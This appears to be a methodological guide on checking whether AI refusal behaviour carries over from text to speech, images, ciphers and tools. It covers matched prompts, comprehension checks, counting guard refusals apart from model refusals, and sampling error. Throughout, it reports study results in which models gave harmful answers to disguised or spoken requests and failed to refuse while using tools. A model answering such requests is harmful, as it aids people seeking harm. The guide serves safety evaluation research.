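| Diffusion model converted from an autoregressive one | The weight change from preference training | The scaling factor γ for each goal | Refusals, until someone shows that they move with the weights |

Only developers who read or steer activations need to redo the estimates for state-space models. A team that relies on refusal training and a separate text guard can skip this step, but still needs to check that the new model refuses.

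## Testing whether alignment has carried over

A team that adds speech or tools to a chat model can compare its refusal rates before and after, but the comparison is easy to misread. A model may look unsafe in speech because it misheard the requests, or look safe because it can't follow them well enough to do harm. The refusals may also come from a filter outside the model. The procedure below checks for these problems in the order a team would meet them.

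### State the intended behaviour first

"Refuses harmful requests" is too vague a standard to test. For a voice assistant, the standard might be that it declines the same requests in speech as in writing and still answers harmless ones. For an agent, the standard has to cover tool calls, which is why conditioned divergence counts unsafe calls on requests the model refused in chat.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) advises researchers to write down a hypothesis that the results could contradict, and to choose one primary measure before seeing any data. A claim of transfer also needs a margin, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice. For example, a team might accept a refusal rate up to five percentage points lower in speech than in text.

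The team should also record whether anyone has trained the model to refuse in the new setting, because if they have, good results would not be evidence that the original refusal training carried over.

### Build matched requests

Each request should appear in both the original and the new setting, with the same meaning. For audio, a team can convert its text tests to speech. For images, it can test every combination of several kinds of picture and several kinds of question. Each harmful request also needs a similar harmless one, so that the team can tell a loss of safety from a loss of ability.

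*LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Li, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of harmful and harmless requests that differ only in intent. For example, a request for an article on trafficking endangered species is paired with one for an article on protecting them. The new setting is a simple substitution cipher, which a model has to learn before it can answer anything. The cipher is artificial, but it lets researchers control exactly what the model has seen in that form.

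The test also requires a model that is safe in the original setting. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 80.3% of plain requests and 78.0% of ciphered ones, a small gap because the model had little alignment to lose.

### Check that the model understood

Before any cipher training, Llama 3 8B gave no harmful answers to ciphered requests, but this is weak evidence of safety because it also got every ciphered test question wrong. After training on harmless ciphered examples, it could solve most of the mathematics problems, and it gave harmful answers to 40.3% of the harmful requests. *The Side Effects of Being Smart* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that reason about several images, where better understanding was associated with more unsafe answers.

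Comprehension-aware scoring calculates safety rates only over requests the model understood. Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, applied it to two audio-language models, using 100 harmful prompts in each of 14 categories, all spoken by one synthetic voice. A judge model classified whether each reply showed understanding, then sorted the replies into four levels: refusals, harmless answers, risky answers with warnings, and plainly harmful answers. The last two levels counted as unsafe.

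| Model | Refused, of those understood | Answered harmlessly | Answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-multimodal | 50.0% | 39.6% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 46.2% | 41.9% | 11.4% |

Aloufi and colleagues also report that safety was a relative 22% worse in speech than in text for Phi-4 and 31% worse for Qwen2-Audio. The small difference between the two models in the table means little, because the judge's safety labels matched a human annotator's only 68% of the time on a small sample.

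The comprehension check has a weakness too. The judge could count a refusal as evidence that the model understood the request, so a stock "I can't help with that" might pass even if the model had misheard.

#### An invented example

Suppose a team sends a model the same 100 harmful requests as text and as speech. The model refuses 90 in text and 60 in speech, so its refusal rate appears to be 30 points lower in speech. But a separate check shows that it didn't understand 25 of the spoken requests. If all 60 refusals were among the 75 it understood, it refused 80% of those.

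The 80% assumes that all 60 refusals were responses to correctly heard requests. If 10 of them were responses to misheard requests, the rate would be 50/75, or 67%. The team should also compare the 80% with the text refusal rate on the same 75 requests, because requests that are easy to hear may also be easier or harder to refuse. It should still publish the 60%, since that is how often the product refused.

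#### Hearing the words and recognising the harm

A more reliable way to check understanding is to ask about each request in a separate conversation. Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) did this in *Safety for Whom?* with 2,902 harmful requests, each a spoken question with a short first-person video like those recorded by smart glasses. They asked each model what the user wanted to do and, separately, whether anyone could be harmed and how. They counted a request as understood only if the model got both right.

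| Model | Understood and refused | Understood but answered unsafely | Refused without understanding | Neither understood nor refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9% | 9.9% | 11.2% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.1% | 35.6% | 7.2% | 22.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 13.9% | 33.0% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
| VITA-1.5 | 4.3% | 9.4% | 21.7% | 64.5% |

Qwen and VITA refused similar shares of all requests (23% and 26%) and of the requests they understood (30% and 31%). But Qwen understood 47% of the requests and VITA only 14%. A team therefore has to report the share understood along with the refusal rates.

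This definition of understanding is too strict for deciding which requests to leave out. If a model correctly identifies what a spoken request says but not why it is dangerous, its safety has failed, and leaving out that case would hide the failure. The team should leave out only requests whose content the model didn't identify, and use the question about harm to find out why the remaining failures happened.

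### Score harm and over-refusal separately

A reply that isn't a refusal may still be harmless, as about 40% of the replies in the audio test were. The team therefore needs to measure the rate of harmful answers as well as the refusal rate. It also needs to measure how often the model refuses the matched harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

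Harm is a more important measure than refusal, but it is harder to label consistently. In a multilingual test, *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) found that replacing the judge model raised the measured rate of unsafe answers from 6.4% to 17.4%, although the two judges agreed on at least 97.9% of refusals. The team should use the same judge in both settings and have people check a sample from each, because a judge may label speech transcripts less accurately than written replies.

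### Count the guard's refusals separately

If a guard blocks a request before it reaches the model, the refusal reveals nothing about the model's alignment. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured how many of a system's refusals came from its guard. A blocked request gets a fixed message in place of a reply from the model, so they could count the two kinds of refusal separately from stored results. They tested a text guard, WildGuard, in front of two vision-language models, with 100 harmful requests in each test:

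| What the guard read | Blocked by the guard | Refused by the model | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder text, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| A disguised request, as the user sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The last row can't occur in a deployed system, because a user who disguises a request doesn't also send the original. It can occur in an evaluation if the test software gives the guard the wrong version of the prompt.

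Counting only total refusals would have hidden the problem with images. On one of the models, a system with a guard that reads images and a system with a text-only guard appeared almost equally safe, with 100 and 91 refusals out of 100. The image-reading guard produced 99 of its system's refusals, but the text-only guard produced none, so the model itself made all 91. A team using the text-only guard would lose most of that protection if it later switched to a less cautious model.

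A guard that issues a high share of the refusals may be blocking requests that the model would have refused anyway. To test the model itself, the team should turn the guard off. If this isn't possible with a hosted model, the result applies only to the whole system.

### Did safety erode, or did it fail to transfer?

If the model is less safe in the new setting, further training may have weakened its refusals everywhere, or they may still work in text but not carry over. Retesting in the original setting helps tell these apart, because if refusals have weakened everywhere, the model should fail there too.

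Li and colleagues also ran a matched ablation, an experiment that changes one part of the training and keeps the rest the same. They added the same refusal examples to the cipher training for Llama 3 8B, either in plain text or in the cipher.

| Refusal examples added | Harmful answers, plain text | Harmful answers, cipher | Mathematics accuracy, cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 40.3% | 64.3% |
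| In plain text | 1.7% | 38.3% | 64.0% |
| In the cipher | 1.0% | 8.3% | 65.3% |

Safety in plain text hardly changed, which is evidence against a general erosion of safety. Training on plain-text refusals barely helped with the cipher, so a general lack of refusal training doesn't explain the failures either. Refusals returned only when the model was trained to refuse in the cipher.

The ablation covers one small model, and the results may differ for speech, since developers often train audio encoders to match text. The table also doesn't show whether the model trained to refuse in the cipher began refusing harmless ciphered requests that sound alarming. But other teams can copy the design by adding the same refusal examples as text in one training run and as recordings in another.

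### Calculate the sampling error

Matched requests give paired results, which make the comparison more precise. Returning to the invented example, suppose the 75 understood requests came out like this:

| | Refused in speech | Not refused in speech | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused in text | 58 | 10 | 68 |
| Not refused in text | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 60 | 15 | 75 |

Let b be the number refused only in text, c the number refused only in speech, and n the number of pairs. The drop in the refusal rate and its standard error are

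$$d=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{SE}(d)=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With b = 10 and c = 2, the drop is 10.7 percentage points and the standard error is 4.5. The 95% confidence interval, which is the drop plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 1.9 to 19.4 points. If the team treated the two sets of results as unrelated, it would get a wider interval, from −0.5 to 21.9 points, and might wrongly report no difference.

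A small test can easily miss a large drop in refusals, so finding no difference wouldn't be evidence of transfer. To claim transfer with a five-point margin, the team needs the whole interval for the drop to lie below five points. If refusals were equally common in both settings and results still differed on 16% of pairs, as they do here, the team would need about 500 understood requests for an 80% chance of meeting that standard. With a quarter of the recordings misunderstood, that means about 670 recordings.

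Small samples also make some published comparisons inconclusive. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) re-examined a claim that OpenAI's o1 was better than earlier models at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. On a public set of 250 harmless requests, o1 handled about 232 correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 222, a lead of 4 percentage points that is within the margin of error of about 5. Larger internal tests did support the claim.

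A perfect score also leaves some uncertainty. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, gives an interval of 96% to 100% for the refusal rate of a model that refused all 100 requests. Recording one request in 48 voices does not produce 48 independent requests, so the team should average each request's results over the voices first, then calculate the error across requests.

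Some differences between settings come from randomness in the model's replies. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) reports that, on one benchmark, Kimi K2.5 refused 236 requests only when it had no tools and another 192 only when it had them. A measure that looks only at requests refused without tools would count the 236 and miss the 192. Running the original setting twice shows how many results change through randomness alone.

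### Test on unfamiliar cases

The team should reserve some types of harm, voices and recording conditions for testing, and not use them in training or in choosing prompts. Results can also depend on the format of the conversation. After cipher training on harmless data, Llama 3 8B answered single requests harmfully 39 percentage points more often in the cipher than in plain text. In three-turn conversations, the difference was only 3 points. A team that tested only the longer conversations would have concluded that refusals had mostly transferred.

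An average score can also hide the cases where a model does worst. Han and colleagues found that Muse Spark 1.2 understood 92.4% of requests that threatened someone visible in the video, but only 65.0% of those that threatened the user.

### What would justify the claim

A team can reasonably say that refusals transferred from text if all of these hold:

1. The model refuses reliably in text and has had no refusal training in the new setting.
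2. It understands most requests in the new setting, and the team reports how many.
3. Among understood requests, the intervals for the drop in refusals and the rise in harmful answers both lie within margins that the team set in advance.
4. Over-refusal on matched harmless requests also stays within its margin.
5. The results come from the model without a guard.
6. The same holds on the unfamiliar cases, with enough requests to test them separately.

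The invented model doesn't meet this standard. The interval for its drop in refusals is 1.9 to 19.4 points, so refusals fell, but the drop could be smaller or larger than the five-point margin. The team would need to test more requests before deciding.
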